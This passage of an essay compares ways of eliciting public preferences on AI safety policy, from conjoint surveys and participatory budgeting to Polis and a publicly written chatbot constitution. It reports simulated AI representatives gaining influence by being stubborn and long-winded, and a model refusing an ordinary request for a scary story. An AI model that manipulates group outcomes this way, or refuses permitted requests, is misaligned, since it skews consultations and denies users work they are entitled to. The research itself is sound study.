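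*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* describes discrete choice experiments as more reliable than other surveys of this kind because they resemble real decisions between products or services. There is some direct evidence for the related conjoint design from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to decide citizenship applications by referendum. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) found that survey respondents who chose between pairs of invented applicants favoured much the same characteristics as the real voters.

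But those voters were familiar with immigrant neighbours and with the kind of decision they were making. No electorate has voted on how much delay to accept for a lower risk of AI catastrophe, so there is no real vote to compare the survey answers with. A government could run a weak test by promising to use the results in setting a real waiting period and telling only a random half of respondents. If the two halves gave similar answers, there would be less reason to worry that survey answers normally have no consequences.

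Careless answers are a more ordinary problem. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, an advantage almost as large as safety's. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check. Neither fact overturns the results, because the order was random and so favoured no feature, and the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check. Careless answers would be more of a concern if a government used such a survey to choose between two nearly equal packages.

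### Changes in very small probabilities

People find it hard to respond in proportion to small risks. A reduction from 0.02% to 0.01% is a hundred times smaller than one from 3% to 2%, but respondents may see both as a small risk getting smaller.

If respondents ignore the size of a risk reduction, the exchange rate between delay and risk can become unreliable. Suppose people would accept one month of delay for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, and also for a reduction of 1 percentage point. The first answer implies 100 months of delay per percentage point of risk, and the second implies one month. An organiser could then produce almost any rate by choosing which probabilities to put in the packages.

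Noetel's survey shows how unclear such answers can be. It found that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. Few people can have a feel for that number, or would notice if it were one in three million. About half refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. A person with 40 years left would gain 20 years from that trade and lose only 0.4 years of expected life to the risk, even if the catastrophe killed everyone.

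The refusal may come from not grasping how small 1% is, or it could equally be a considered view. Someone who cares about her children, or about whether there will be any future generations, has much more to lose than 0.4 years, and she may not believe that AI would deliver the benefits.

Researchers can reduce the problem by describing risks as numbers of people or by comparing them with familiar dangers. They can also test for it by showing one random group a policy that removes one point of risk and another a policy that removes two. If the second group accepts about twice as much delay, the exchange rate deserves some confidence. If both groups accept the same delay, the survey has measured a general wish for caution, and regulators should not use its exchange rate.

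### Jones's calculation from the value of a life

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) avoids these difficulties by not asking citizens about AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger arises once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of income every year on reducing it could be justified, provided the spending works.

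Whether it works is central to Jones's model. A typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk, and the best share to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious figure is 0.01. He assumes a 1% risk and values the rest of an average American's life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

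Jones's fuller calculation assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Halving either the risk or the value of a life reduces this to 8.3%, and counting one future generation as large as the present population raises it to 29.5%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, but in a third of them the best amount is zero, mostly because the risk is low and safety measures hardly work. In the abstract of his National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year "can be justified" in most of the cases he considers.

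Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), calculate that it would be worth giving up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. Their risk is ten times larger than Jones's and they assume it can be removed completely, so the two results are closer than they look.

Public preferences enter Jones's calculation indirectly, through official values of a life. These rest largely on how people treat ordinary dangers, for example how much extra pay they want for risky work. Applying these values to AI assumes that people would value protection from extinction in the same way as protection from an accident at work. The benefit is that the value of safety rises in strict proportion to the risk removed, whereas in survey answers it often does not.

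The assumption could be wrong in either direction. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. The Australians who refused a 1% risk for 20 more years of life apparently disagree. They may be misjudging small probabilities, or may care about something that a value based on individual deaths leaves out.

A conjoint experiment could put both approaches in the same units. Suppose each month of delay cost every American $850, or 1% of GDP per person. On Jones's figures, people should then accept about 118 months of delay to remove one percentage point of risk. If respondents would accept only four months, that would suggest either that the official value of a life greatly overstates what people would give up for AI safety, or that respondents didn't believe the risk they read about. Asking them for their own estimate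 of the risk would help distinguish between these explanations.

Jones treats safety as a single thing to buy, so his model can't show how to divide the money between testing, licensing and shutdown capacity. A conjoint experiment can compare ready-made packages of these measures, but when there are many measures, giving people a budget and letting them put together their own package is more natural.

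## Dividing a limited budget among AI safety measures

In a participatory value evaluation (PVE), people choose a set of public measures within a budget. In a PVE on frontier AI, a participant might see ten safety measures, each with its cost and expected effects, and a budget that covers about half of them.

Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019), in *An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation*, present the method as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis, in which economists value a public project by how much people would pay for its effects out of their own income. They argue that people can want one thing as consumers and another as citizens. Californians, for example, voted by a large majority to ban battery-cage eggs when those were the eggs they bought most. Similarly, someone might refuse to pay extra for a chatbot from a more careful company and still want the government to spend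 tax money on testing every company's models.

### Fixed and flexible budgets

The organisers of a PVE list the measures and describe the cost and expected impacts of each. Each respondent then picks a portfolio, meaning any combination of measures that the budget covers. Leftover money goes to the next year, so respondents who dislike every measure can choose none. Respondents then explain in writing why they picked each measure. Those who feel unqualified can delegate the choice to an expert, who fills in the same survey and whose portfolio then counts as theirs.

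Some PVEs have a fixed budget. In the flexible version, respondents can raise the tax on every household to pay for more measures, or choose fewer measures and receive a tax rebate.

The table shows what the three groups in the invented example might choose in each version, when testing (A), licensing (B) and shutdown capacity (C) cost 40 units each and the government has 80.

| | Fixed budget of 80 | Flexible budget | Change in tax |
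|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A and B | A | 40 less |
| Group 2 | A and C | A and C | None |
| Group 3 | B and C | A, B and C | 40 more |

A fixed budget ensures that every citizen chooses a package the government can afford, which separate yes-or-no votes do not. But two groups still support each measure, so the tie remains. The answers also don't always show why a citizen left a measure out, a problem Dekker, Koster and Mouter (2024) address in *A micro-econometric framework for Participatory Value Evaluation*. A citizen who picks A and B has spent the whole budget, so nobody can tell whether she rejected C or could not afford it. If she had picked only A and left 40 units unspent, it would be clear that she preferred saving the money to buying B or C.

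The flexible version provides some of this missing information. Group 1 prefers a tax cut to licensing, while group 3 will pay more tax to have testing as well. All three groups now choose A, two choose C and one chooses B. They still recommend an average budget of 80, to be spent on testing and shutdown capacity.

The result depends on how large the tax looks. If a unit were €1 million and the country had eight million households, as the Netherlands does, the third measure would add €5 to each household's tax. Many people would agree to that without much thought, and might then agree to a fourth and a fifth measure too.

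### Dikes along the Waal

The first PVE, in 2018, helped the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management decide how to prevent floods along the river Waal. Four places on the river fell short of the safety standards. At each one, respondents had to choose between stronger dikes and a more expensive combination of dike work and extra room for the river to flood safely. Both gave the same protection, but the combination was better for nature and recreation. Respondents could spend the rest of a €700 million budget on six other projects, two of them roads.

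About 2,900 people took part. With the fixed budget, 60% to 78% chose the combination at each place, and only 19% chose the more expensive road project, a wider A2 motorway. People who lived near the river answered much like everyone else. The combination was least popular at Oosterhout, where some households would have had to move.

Between 15% and 20% of respondents delegated their choice; the figure differs between two papers about the study. The survey company paid those who delegated about a third of the usual reward, and more people might have delegated for full pay. The three experts they could choose from disagreed. At Oosterhout, an environmental scientist preferred ordinary dikes, while a government programme manager and a member of a water policy committee chose the combination. Such differences would probably be larger in a PVE on frontier AI. Delegating to a security researcher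 at an AI company could have quite different results from delegating to an academic critic of the industry, so the experts would need to be chosen as carefully as the measures.

### From choices to a ranking

Counting how often people picked each project is not enough to find the best package, because the projects have different costs. Dekker, Koster and Mouter (2019), in *The economics of participatory value evaluation*, therefore estimated how much people valued each one. They assumed that a respondent picks a project when

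value of the project / cost of the project ≥ value of one unspent euro

In the researchers' model, a project's value depends on its general appeal, its stated impacts and a random term for unobserved factors. Each respondent saw one of 40 versions of the survey, with different costs and impacts, and the researchers used these differences to estimate how much each impact mattered. For instance, "substantial" improvements to both biodiversity and recreation made a combination project about 1.8 times as attractive as one with no improvement. The researchers then calculated the total value of every affordable package, weighting all households equally, and ranked the packages.

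The best package can leave out the most valuable measure. Suppose that in the invented example testing cost 50 units instead of 40, and that people valued testing at 90, licensing at 60, shutdown capacity at 80 and each unspent unit at 1. The budget could then no longer cover testing together with either of the other measures. Funding testing alone would be worth 120, including 30 for the unspent units. Funding licensing and shutdown capacity would use the whole budget and be worth 140.

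In the river study, the best package for €700 million included the combination at all four places, two water management projects and the cheaper of the two roads. None of the ten best packages included the wider A2, even when the researchers cut its cost to €150 million. Each of the ten had an 87% or 88% probability of being better than the ordinary dikes alone, so the ministry could be fairly sure about dropping the wider A2 but much less sure which package to adopt.

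The flexible version went less well. Its estimates implied that people would give up nearly all their private consumption to pay for public projects. Dekker and colleagues set this result aside and used a budget of €716 million, enough for the nine projects that people valued above their cost. Respondents had recommended an average budget of €688 million, slightly less than the government had, so the absurd tax came from the model rather than the public. A government that wanted to know how much tax people would pay for AI safety should look first at the budgets they chose.

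A more serious problem for using this method on AI is that respondents took little notice of how much safety they were buying. Neither the number of floods a project would prevent nor its level of flood protection had a detectable effect on their choices. The estimates implied that people preferred projects that forced more households to move. This contradicted many of the written answers, and the researchers dropped that impact from the analysis. Only a few projects differed in flood protection, so a larger study might have found an effect. But safety measures for frontier AI would differ mainly in how much risk they remove, and people have far less experience of that risk than the Dutch have of floods.

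### Comparing PVE with cost-benefit analysis

The river study could not show whether PVE leads to different decisions than cost-benefit analysis, because many of its projects had no such analysis. In *Contrasting the recommendations of participatory value evaluation and cost-benefit analysis*, Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2021) applied both methods to 16 transport projects around Amsterdam. The projects would have cost €386.5 million together, and 2,498 residents had €100 million to spend. The table shows each project's position in the two rankings.

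| Type of project | Cost-benefit analysis | PVE |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 12, 13, 15 |
| Safety | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Cycling | 9, 10, 12, 14, 15 | 5, 8, 9, 10, 14 |
| Public transport | 11, 13, 16 | 7, 11, 16 |

Much of the difference comes from the value of time. At official Dutch prices, saving travellers a total of one million minutes a day is worth as much as preventing about 14 traffic deaths a year. In the PVE, the same saving was worth less than preventing a third of one death a year, although the estimate for travel time was too imprecise to rule out zero. The two methods gave similar results for safety, with one death counting as much as 8.3 serious injuries in the PVE and 8.7 at official prices. A PVE can therefore estimate how much of one public good is worth a given amount of another without asking anyone to put a price on a life.

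Respondents' written reasons explain some of the other differences. They wanted a car tunnel at a busy crossing partly because of near misses and general chaos, which a count of deaths and injuries leaves out. In the village of Ilpendam, pedestrians ran across a main road against a red light to catch their bus, which the transport authority had not known. Extra traffic police were chosen by 281 people because they thought enforcing the law was right in itself.

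People also ignored some of the information they were given. The organisers stated in the survey that one cycling route would not affect safety, yet 23% of the reasons for choosing it concerned safety. Residents who cycle there may know better than the officials, but someone who assumes that a licence makes AI safer, whatever they are told, has no comparable experience to draw on.

The ranking was uncertain. The most popular project had only a 56% probability of being better than saving the money, and most projects were close to 50%. One reason is that many respondents chose the tunnel and a traffic education programme for children, which together cost €90 million, so their answers contained almost no information about the other 14 projects. A list of AI measures with one or two expensive favourites would have the same problem, which organisers could reduce by giving different respondents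 different budgets.

Respondents liked the exercise, which took most of them about 20 minutes. Most felt convinced of their choice (88%) and approved of involving citizens in such decisions (94%). The shares for each project changed little across four survey rounds over nine months, which suggests that the answers were more than guesses. However, PVE's inventors ran both Dutch studies, and Dutch voters know roads and dikes well.

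### Simulated citizens and a budget for AI

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) used budgets on AI policy in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, mainly to test whether an AI agent can represent a person in a discussion. They all work at Google DeepMind, an AI developer that could use such a system for its own consultations.

The researchers first used fictional participants instead of real people. A language model wrote life stories for 368 fictional Americans, or personas. The personas' discussions were about rules for swarms, which are large groups of AI agents working together. In each discussion, AI agents interviewed five personas, then each agent argued for its own persona while another AI system drafted the policy. AI mediators that draft group statements for human participants work similarly.

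In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest possible round. Of the final policies, 916 required human approval for some of a swarm's actions. The personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it in another group's policy 69% of the time. They rated how well each policy represented their views on a scale from 1 to 5, giving their own group's policy an average of 4.65 and the other group's 3.97.

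This looks like the blanket approval that polls on AI safeguards produce. A written policy can include everyone's favourite rule, so no persona had to give one up. The agents may also have agreed because language models tend towards consensus. The researchers wanted real disagreement, so they switched to a budget, in which the agents had to divide 100% among four priorities on one of six topics. On cybersecurity, for example, the priorities were AI defences for computer systems, payments by companies whose AI is used in attacks, certification, and better tools for individuals.

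The budget did produce more varied results, and the researchers used it in 5,947 simulated discussions to find out what gives an agent influence. They measured how close the group's final budget came to the one the agent's persona wanted. Suppose a persona wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25. The differences add up to 40 points, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80.

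Agents had more influence when their personas included instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferred percentages. Exaggerating the percentages worked less well than stating them truthfully. Agents that spoke later in each round also had more influence. It made no difference whether agents argued with logic or with personal stories. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least.

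The researchers then ran another 6,000 discussions in which all the agents used Google's Gemini models. The table shows the size of the effects in these discussions. The first two rows show the reported effect multiplied by the full range of the instruction.

| Difference between agents | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| About 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
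| Stating preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |

These gains are substantial relative to the benefit of taking part at all. A persona's own group came only 6.2 points closer to the persona's wishes than a group in which it had no agent. If the effects add up, a persona could gain about as much from having a long-winded and stubborn agent instead of a brief and cooperative one as it gained from having any agent. A public consultation that worked this way would reward people who knew how to instruct their agents.

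These results help show how a system of AI representatives could go wrong, because the agents in a real consultation would be much the same software. They are not evidence about what Americans want, and the researchers did not intend the personas to forecast human behaviour.

### What 746 people thought of the process

Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 746 Americans, whom they recruited online with quotas for age, gender, race and party. Each person helped to set a budget in three ways, in random order and on randomly chosen topics:

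- In direct discussion, the person debated with four AI agents that played personas.
- With an AI representative, an agent interviewed the person and then took part in the discussion on their behalf.
- With a single AI, one system interviewed the person and wrote the budget itself, using four invented interviews as well.

Average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the AI representative and 6.1 for the single AI. People also rated the procedure fairer with the AI representative than with the single AI, and their fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the AI representative and direct discussion.

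According to the paper's abstract, representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from the questionnaire people answered after each process. The share was lower on the other two measures of satisfaction, at about 58% when people compared the three processes at the end and about 40% in the ratings they gave during the process.

"Direct discussion" also didn't involve any other people. When the researchers asked how AI representatives would compare with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but participants hadn't tried such a discussion in the experiment. The ratings therefore show that people would rather speak for themselves than have an AI speak for them, at least when all the other participants are AIs. They don't establish whether AI representatives are a good substitute for a meeting of citizens.

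People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after being represented. The difference suggests that taking part makes people reconsider slightly more. The 13.9 points are harder to interpret because no group answered twice without either, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency.

Participants whose agents were less cooperative were more eager to have a representative, and one person with a milder agent complained that it had been "steamrolled". Stubbornness was one of the qualities that gave simulated agents extra influence. If everyone asked for a stubborn agent, the advantage would disappear and the discussions would get worse. Organisers could prevent this by fixing the agents' manner and message length. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

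The budgets in this experiment were much simpler than those in a PVE. None of the priorities had a price or an estimated effect, and the researchers had worded them partly so that the personas would spread their money fairly evenly. One priority was to let scientists use AI in biological research without tight restrictions, and another was to restrict that use tightly. Giving 25% to each shows something about a person's sympathies, but no ministry could carry out that budget, because more money does not buy more of both freedom and restriction. The percentages are better read as weights, like the credits in quadratic voting, than as spending.

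### Adding experts' costs to public ratings

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, left the budgeting to a computer. They looked for packages of measures against three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Their program gives each package a score:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public rating

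The user chooses the weights α, β and γ, so an official could, for instance, put more emphasis on cost or on what the public wants.

Members of the public read short stories about the harms, suggested measures that various organisations should take, and rated how much they agreed with each measure (1 to 7) and how high a priority it was (1 to 3). A measure's public rating is its average agreement multiplied by its average priority. The four researchers estimated the costs themselves, on a scale from 1 (within existing budgets) to 3 (substantial new funding or major changes). They could also mark a measure as legally or technically impossible.

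To estimate the harm reduction, a language model rewrote each story as if the package were in force. A model then scored how severe the harm was and how many people it affected in the original and rewritten versions. On a test set of 18 stories, the model's severity scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratings of 109 people. The scores are therefore a fair guide to how severe readers think the harm in a story is, but they are not evidence that the policy would work. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the result perceived harm reduction.

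The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined into more than two billion packages. The program searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and slightly alters the best packages found so far. The table shows averages across the three harms for some of the weightings tried.

| Weighting | Measures chosen | Fall in severity (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 1 | 1.28 |
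| Mostly harm reduction | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm reduction and cost only | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |

A package with a single measure reduced severity nearly three quarters as much as eleven measures did. It seems more likely that a language model rewriting a story to include a policy usually writes about a policy that succeeds than that one good rule is that effective, though it might be.

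The formula itself also favours small packages. It adds up the costs of the measures but averages their public ratings, so adding a measure always raises a package's cost and can easily lower its rating. The researchers chose the average to avoid rewarding packages that include everything. But that choice is part of the reason the first row has only one measure, so the result doesn't prove that the public wants only one.

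The people who rated the measures did not have to work within a budget. In the paper's four printed examples, average agreement ranged from 5.8 to 7 out of 7. The lowest average was for a measure the researchers considered impossible, legal action by the government against news organisations that spread fake news. The system accounts for trade-offs, but whoever sets the weights decides how to make them. The system would be more informative about the public if citizens set the weights, or if their choices in a PVE replaced the ratings.

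### Costs in time, freedom and market position

PVE works best for measures that governments pay for. Mouter and colleagues recommend willingness-to-pay methods for policies that impose costs only on private companies, and many AI safeguards nearly fit that description. Emergency shutdown capacity fits into a PVE fairly well because it needs public staff and equipment. Licensing needs little more than an office, and its main burdens are paperwork for developers and delayed products for users. A survey that listed only each measure's cost to the government would omit these burdens and make licensing seem cheaper than it is.

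One solution is to give people a budget in something other than money, such as time. Suppose a government decides that safety checks may delay a new frontier model by at most 60 days. Tests for help with cyberattacks take 20 days, tests for help with biological weapons take 30, and an outside review of the developer's security takes 25. All three would take 75 days, so respondents would have to leave out or shorten one. Their answers would be in days, a unit a regulator can use. This design makes sense only for checks that must follow one another, because three teams working at the same time could finish in 30 days. A flexible version could let people extend the delay, as long as the survey told them which benefits would arrive later.

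Staff time, which Anthropic had to divide in November, could be budgeted in the same way. Freedom is harder to budget. A rule that users of powerful models must prove their identity would take away some of their privacy, and there is no natural unit for subtracting that loss from a total. Organisers could describe the loss as an impact of the measure, just as the river study described the households that would have to move. The loss would then influence people's choices without limiting them. A country's lead over its competitors presents a different difficulty, because how much a measure reduces it depends on whether other countries adopt the measure too. Respondents could fill in the survey twice, once assuming that competitors follow and once assuming that they don't.

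### Whose list and whose numbers

The result of a PVE also depends on the organisers' figures. In the river study, Dekker and colleagues recalculated the ranking assuming that the combination projects would do less for nature and recreation. The package in fifth place moved to first. It had ordinary dikes at Oosterhout, with some of the savings going to two other flood protection projects.

A PVE on frontier AI would depend on the same disputed expert estimates of risk as a conjoint experiment. Respondents might also ignore the figures, as they apparently did with flood protection. A measure with a reassuring name, such as the off switch, could then be chosen whether or not it worked.

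PVE already includes a partial remedy, since different respondents see different costs and impacts. Organisers could use optimistic experts' estimates in some versions of the survey and pessimistic experts' estimates in others. If the same package ranked first in both, the disagreement among experts would matter little for the decision. If not, officials would know which estimate to improve before acting.

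The usual analysis also assumes that the value of a package is the sum of the values of its parts. A citizen who wants licensing only if there is also testing can choose both or neither, but a model that adds up separate values can't represent that connection. Researchers would have to include such pairs in the model, or show some respondents a list without testing and see whether fewer of them chose licensing.

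Officials and researchers strongly influence the list of options. In Amsterdam, the researchers selected the 16 projects with managers at the transport authority, and its civil servants estimated the impacts. Barnett and colleagues started from the public's suggestions, but any one of the four researchers could rule a measure out as impossible, and only 22 of the 31 measures against political manipulation remained. Some of these exclusions are debatable. For example, the researchers rejected labels on AI-generated social media posts because nobody can yet identify all such posts, but a law could require labels on the ones that platforms do recognise.

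A good list for frontier AI would need measures specific enough to have a price, a responsible body and an estimated effect. Few citizens will work out a proposal in that much detail without a reason to make the effort.

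## Rewarding specific proposals from the public

Every consultation has a scoring rule that determines which submissions rank highest. If the rule ranks submissions by how many people approve of them, a citizen who spends an evening working out who should test a model, and when, may rank below someone who wrote one agreeable sentence.

### Two statements under four rules

Suppose citizens read two statements. The first is "AI should be safe." The second is "The national testing agency must block any model that helps novices build biological weapons until the developer fixes it, even if that takes 60 days." The second statement specifies an actor (the agency), a trigger (a test result), an action (blocking the release) and a downside (a delay of up to 60 days).

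The citizens fall into two groups with different outlooks, one of 60 people and one of 40. In the larger group, 95% agree with the first statement and 80% with the second. In the smaller group, 90% agree with the first and 50% with the second.

| Scoring rule | "AI should be safe" | Testing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all citizens who agree | 93% | 68% |
| Agreement across groups (one group's share times the other's) | 0.86 | 0.40 |
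| Share who choose it when they see both | 40% | 60% |
| Actor, trigger, action and cost named | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The testing proposal scores lower than the first statement on popularity, and the gap is wider on agreement across groups because half of the smaller group objects to the proposal. People usually object to details, which the first statement lacks.

Pairwise comparison, in the third row, doesn't let people approve both statements. The table assumes that 60 people choose the testing proposal because it would change something. They could just as reasonably choose the other statement, since a safe AI presumably wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Pairwise comparison therefore produces a ranking, but specific proposals won't necessarily come first.

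Organisers could use the checklist in the last row to decide which proposals qualify for a prize or an official reply. It measures only how detailed a proposal is, so a foolish one could score four out of four. It works better as an entry condition, with the public then choosing among the proposals that meet it.

### A wiki survey on AI safety

A wiki survey lets participants add their own answers. In the pairwise kind, participants choose between two statements at a time, and software ranks the statements based on their wins and losses. Each person needs to read only a small part of the list.

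The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, ran such a survey with OpenAI in June 2023. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that 1,000 Americans, matched to the census on age, gender, income and region, completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. The organisers wrote the first 92 statements, and participants added 44 that passed moderation. The survey platform, All Our Ideas, gave each of the 136 statements a priority score. A score of 67 means that a statement would beat a randomly chosen rival about two times out of three.

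| Rank | Statement (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI and don't over-rely on something they don't understand | 67 |
| 2 | There is sufficient regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | AI has controls for facts, hate speech, violence and harmful questions | 64 |
| 4 | AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and developers are open about how it works | 63 |
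| 132 | People don't get too attached to chatbots | 37 |
| 133 | The model repeats what its user will agree with | 37 |
| 134 | AI is regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| 135 | AI is as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| 136 | AI runs wild without regulations | 20 |

The survey separated more popular proposals from less popular ones, which most polls on AI safeguards fail to do, but being specific didn't help a proposal rank higher. The statement ranked fourth is close to "AI should be safe", while a call to assess models for harm both before and after release came 33rd. "Sufficient" regulation came second, and everyone can agree to that because each person decides how much is sufficient. Regulation on the model of nuclear weapons came third from last.

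The survey's wording also made some results hard to interpret. A statement about AI spreading misinformation ranked 8th, and one about its use for disinformation ranked 35th. Specialists distinguish the two by whether the falsehood is deliberate, but few participants are likely to have done so. Scores in the middle of the list may be so close that a gap of 27 places means little. The statement ranked 133rd, as printed, seems to be missing a "not", so its low score could mean that people dislike flattery or that they don't mind it.

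Participants wrote all the top five statements. Citizens Foundation, which runs the platform, takes this as evidence in *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) that the public expanded the experts' agenda. If authorship made no difference, the chance of all five coming from the 44 statements participants added would be about 0.3%, so something favoured them. People may have written about what mattered to them. Several of the five combine two or three wishes in one sentence, which gives more people a reason to choose them. Added statements probably also collected fewer votes, and scores based on few votes are more likely to land at either end of a list.

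The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. Human oversight, public understanding and governance had the highest average scores. Misuse came fourth, and risks from advanced AI, such as agents taking over, came sixth. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded from this that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. The result could also come from scoring remedies and risks together, since good governance is a remedy for every risk on the list.

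Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements nobody could act on. Their example of the last kind was that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". Whether a proposal is actionable depends on who receives it. OpenAI was unlikely to act on that one, but a legislature could act on a narrower version, such as the temporary bans American pollsters have asked about.

### Polis and agreement across groups

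Polis, an online tool that Taiwanese civic groups have used for public consultations, has a different scoring rule. Participants see statements one at a time, vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add their own for others to vote on. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Using only the votes, not the text of the statements, it places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and groups them by position. Organisers can then look for statements that every group supports.

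In 2023 the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese community vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute used Polis to ask about priorities for AI governance. Theirs was one of ten teams that OpenAI funded. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that an international group put forward 389 statements, of which 307 won at least 70% agreement and 171 won at least 90%.

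A list of 307 priorities does not help an official choose among them. Participants could agree with every statement, as in a poll, and many statements were as general as a call for regulation to "ensure transparency in AI usage", which 75 people supported and 6 opposed. The participants were also self-selected. About half lived in the UK, half worked in or around AI, and 65% were male.

People agreed much less on a harder question, whether an AI system should change its answers on subjects such as women's rights to suit local culture or law. In a group of young people from around the world, 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement. In Taiwan, 43 of 75 did, but only 2 reached 90%. Devine and colleagues conclude that public consensus on AI may break down when people face narrower decisions. Different people answered the two questions, so the wording can't account for all of the difference.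 Counting agreement also misses clear rejections. Of the young people who took a side, 79% opposed giving different answers on women's rights in different countries, which is as useful to a developer as 79% in favour.

Participants supported a permanent global forum for AI regulation but rejected a global agency. A forum is easier to support because it doesn't commit anyone to anything. Similarly, support for cooperation in Fathom's survey fell when the United States would have to give up some control.

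### A public constitution for a chatbot

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went further in 2023 by training a model on what people wrote. Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a list of principles that an AI system uses to judge the model's answers during training. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 Americans on Polis what rules a chatbot should follow. To avoid spam, they invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.

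Participants submitted 1,127 statements, but moderation reduced the pool to 275. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements, and statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". A model that only writes answers can't call the police, but the statement proposes an action that a government or a company could consider.

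The researchers rewrote other statements, for example by expanding "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users. They merged overlapping statements, then turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two answers. This last step changed the meaning of some rules. Participants had written that AI should never control humans, but the instruction in the constitution is to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", which turns an absolute ban into a matter of degree.

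Huang and colleagues chose statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group that agreed with a statement (second row of the first table). Polis found two groups, and the cutoff was 0.723. If both groups agreed at the same rate, that rate had to be about 85%. Even if one group was unanimous, 72% of the other had to agree.

The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes the public constitution as a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles would bind users who disagree with them. The cutoff is far stricter than a majority, but a weaker form of the criticism still holds. A tenth of participants could share a strong objection and have almost no effect on the score if Polis did not put them in their own group.

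The more serious problem is that the cutoff selected some principles too vague for a trainer to learn much from. The 75 principles in the public constitution include choosing the response that is "most acceptable", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one with "the most good qualities". Huang and colleagues suggest that the high agreement shows common ground across partisan divides. Some of it may, but it is hard to know how much when people are voting on statements as uncontroversial as that a chatbot should be respectful.

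The researchers had written two of the failed statements themselves to start the discussion. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the groups, so the rule removed the clearest trade-off on the list, and the constitution doesn't cover it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't address conflicts between principles and left them to the model.

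The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well in language and mathematics. It also refused to tell a "very scary story about death", apparently because the public had asked for the "least scary" response. People who endorse that principle in a survey may still want a scary story when they ask for one.

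### From principles to examples

These three exercises date from 2023. The main successors have moved from general statements to examples of what a model might write.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests, ranking four possible answers to each request and explaining their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

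Examples leave less room for vague agreement than principles do. But participants never saw the proposed changes to the rules, so they couldn't correct a misreading of their views. OpenAI also states that participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another. People could approve of erotica, for instance, without considering the safety of children who might see it.

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published the reasons behind such choices in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They had asked the same participants to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and to add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, people's criteria were specific enough for a developer to check: they asked for evidence from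 real trials, arguments on both sides and serious attention to whether people would work less.

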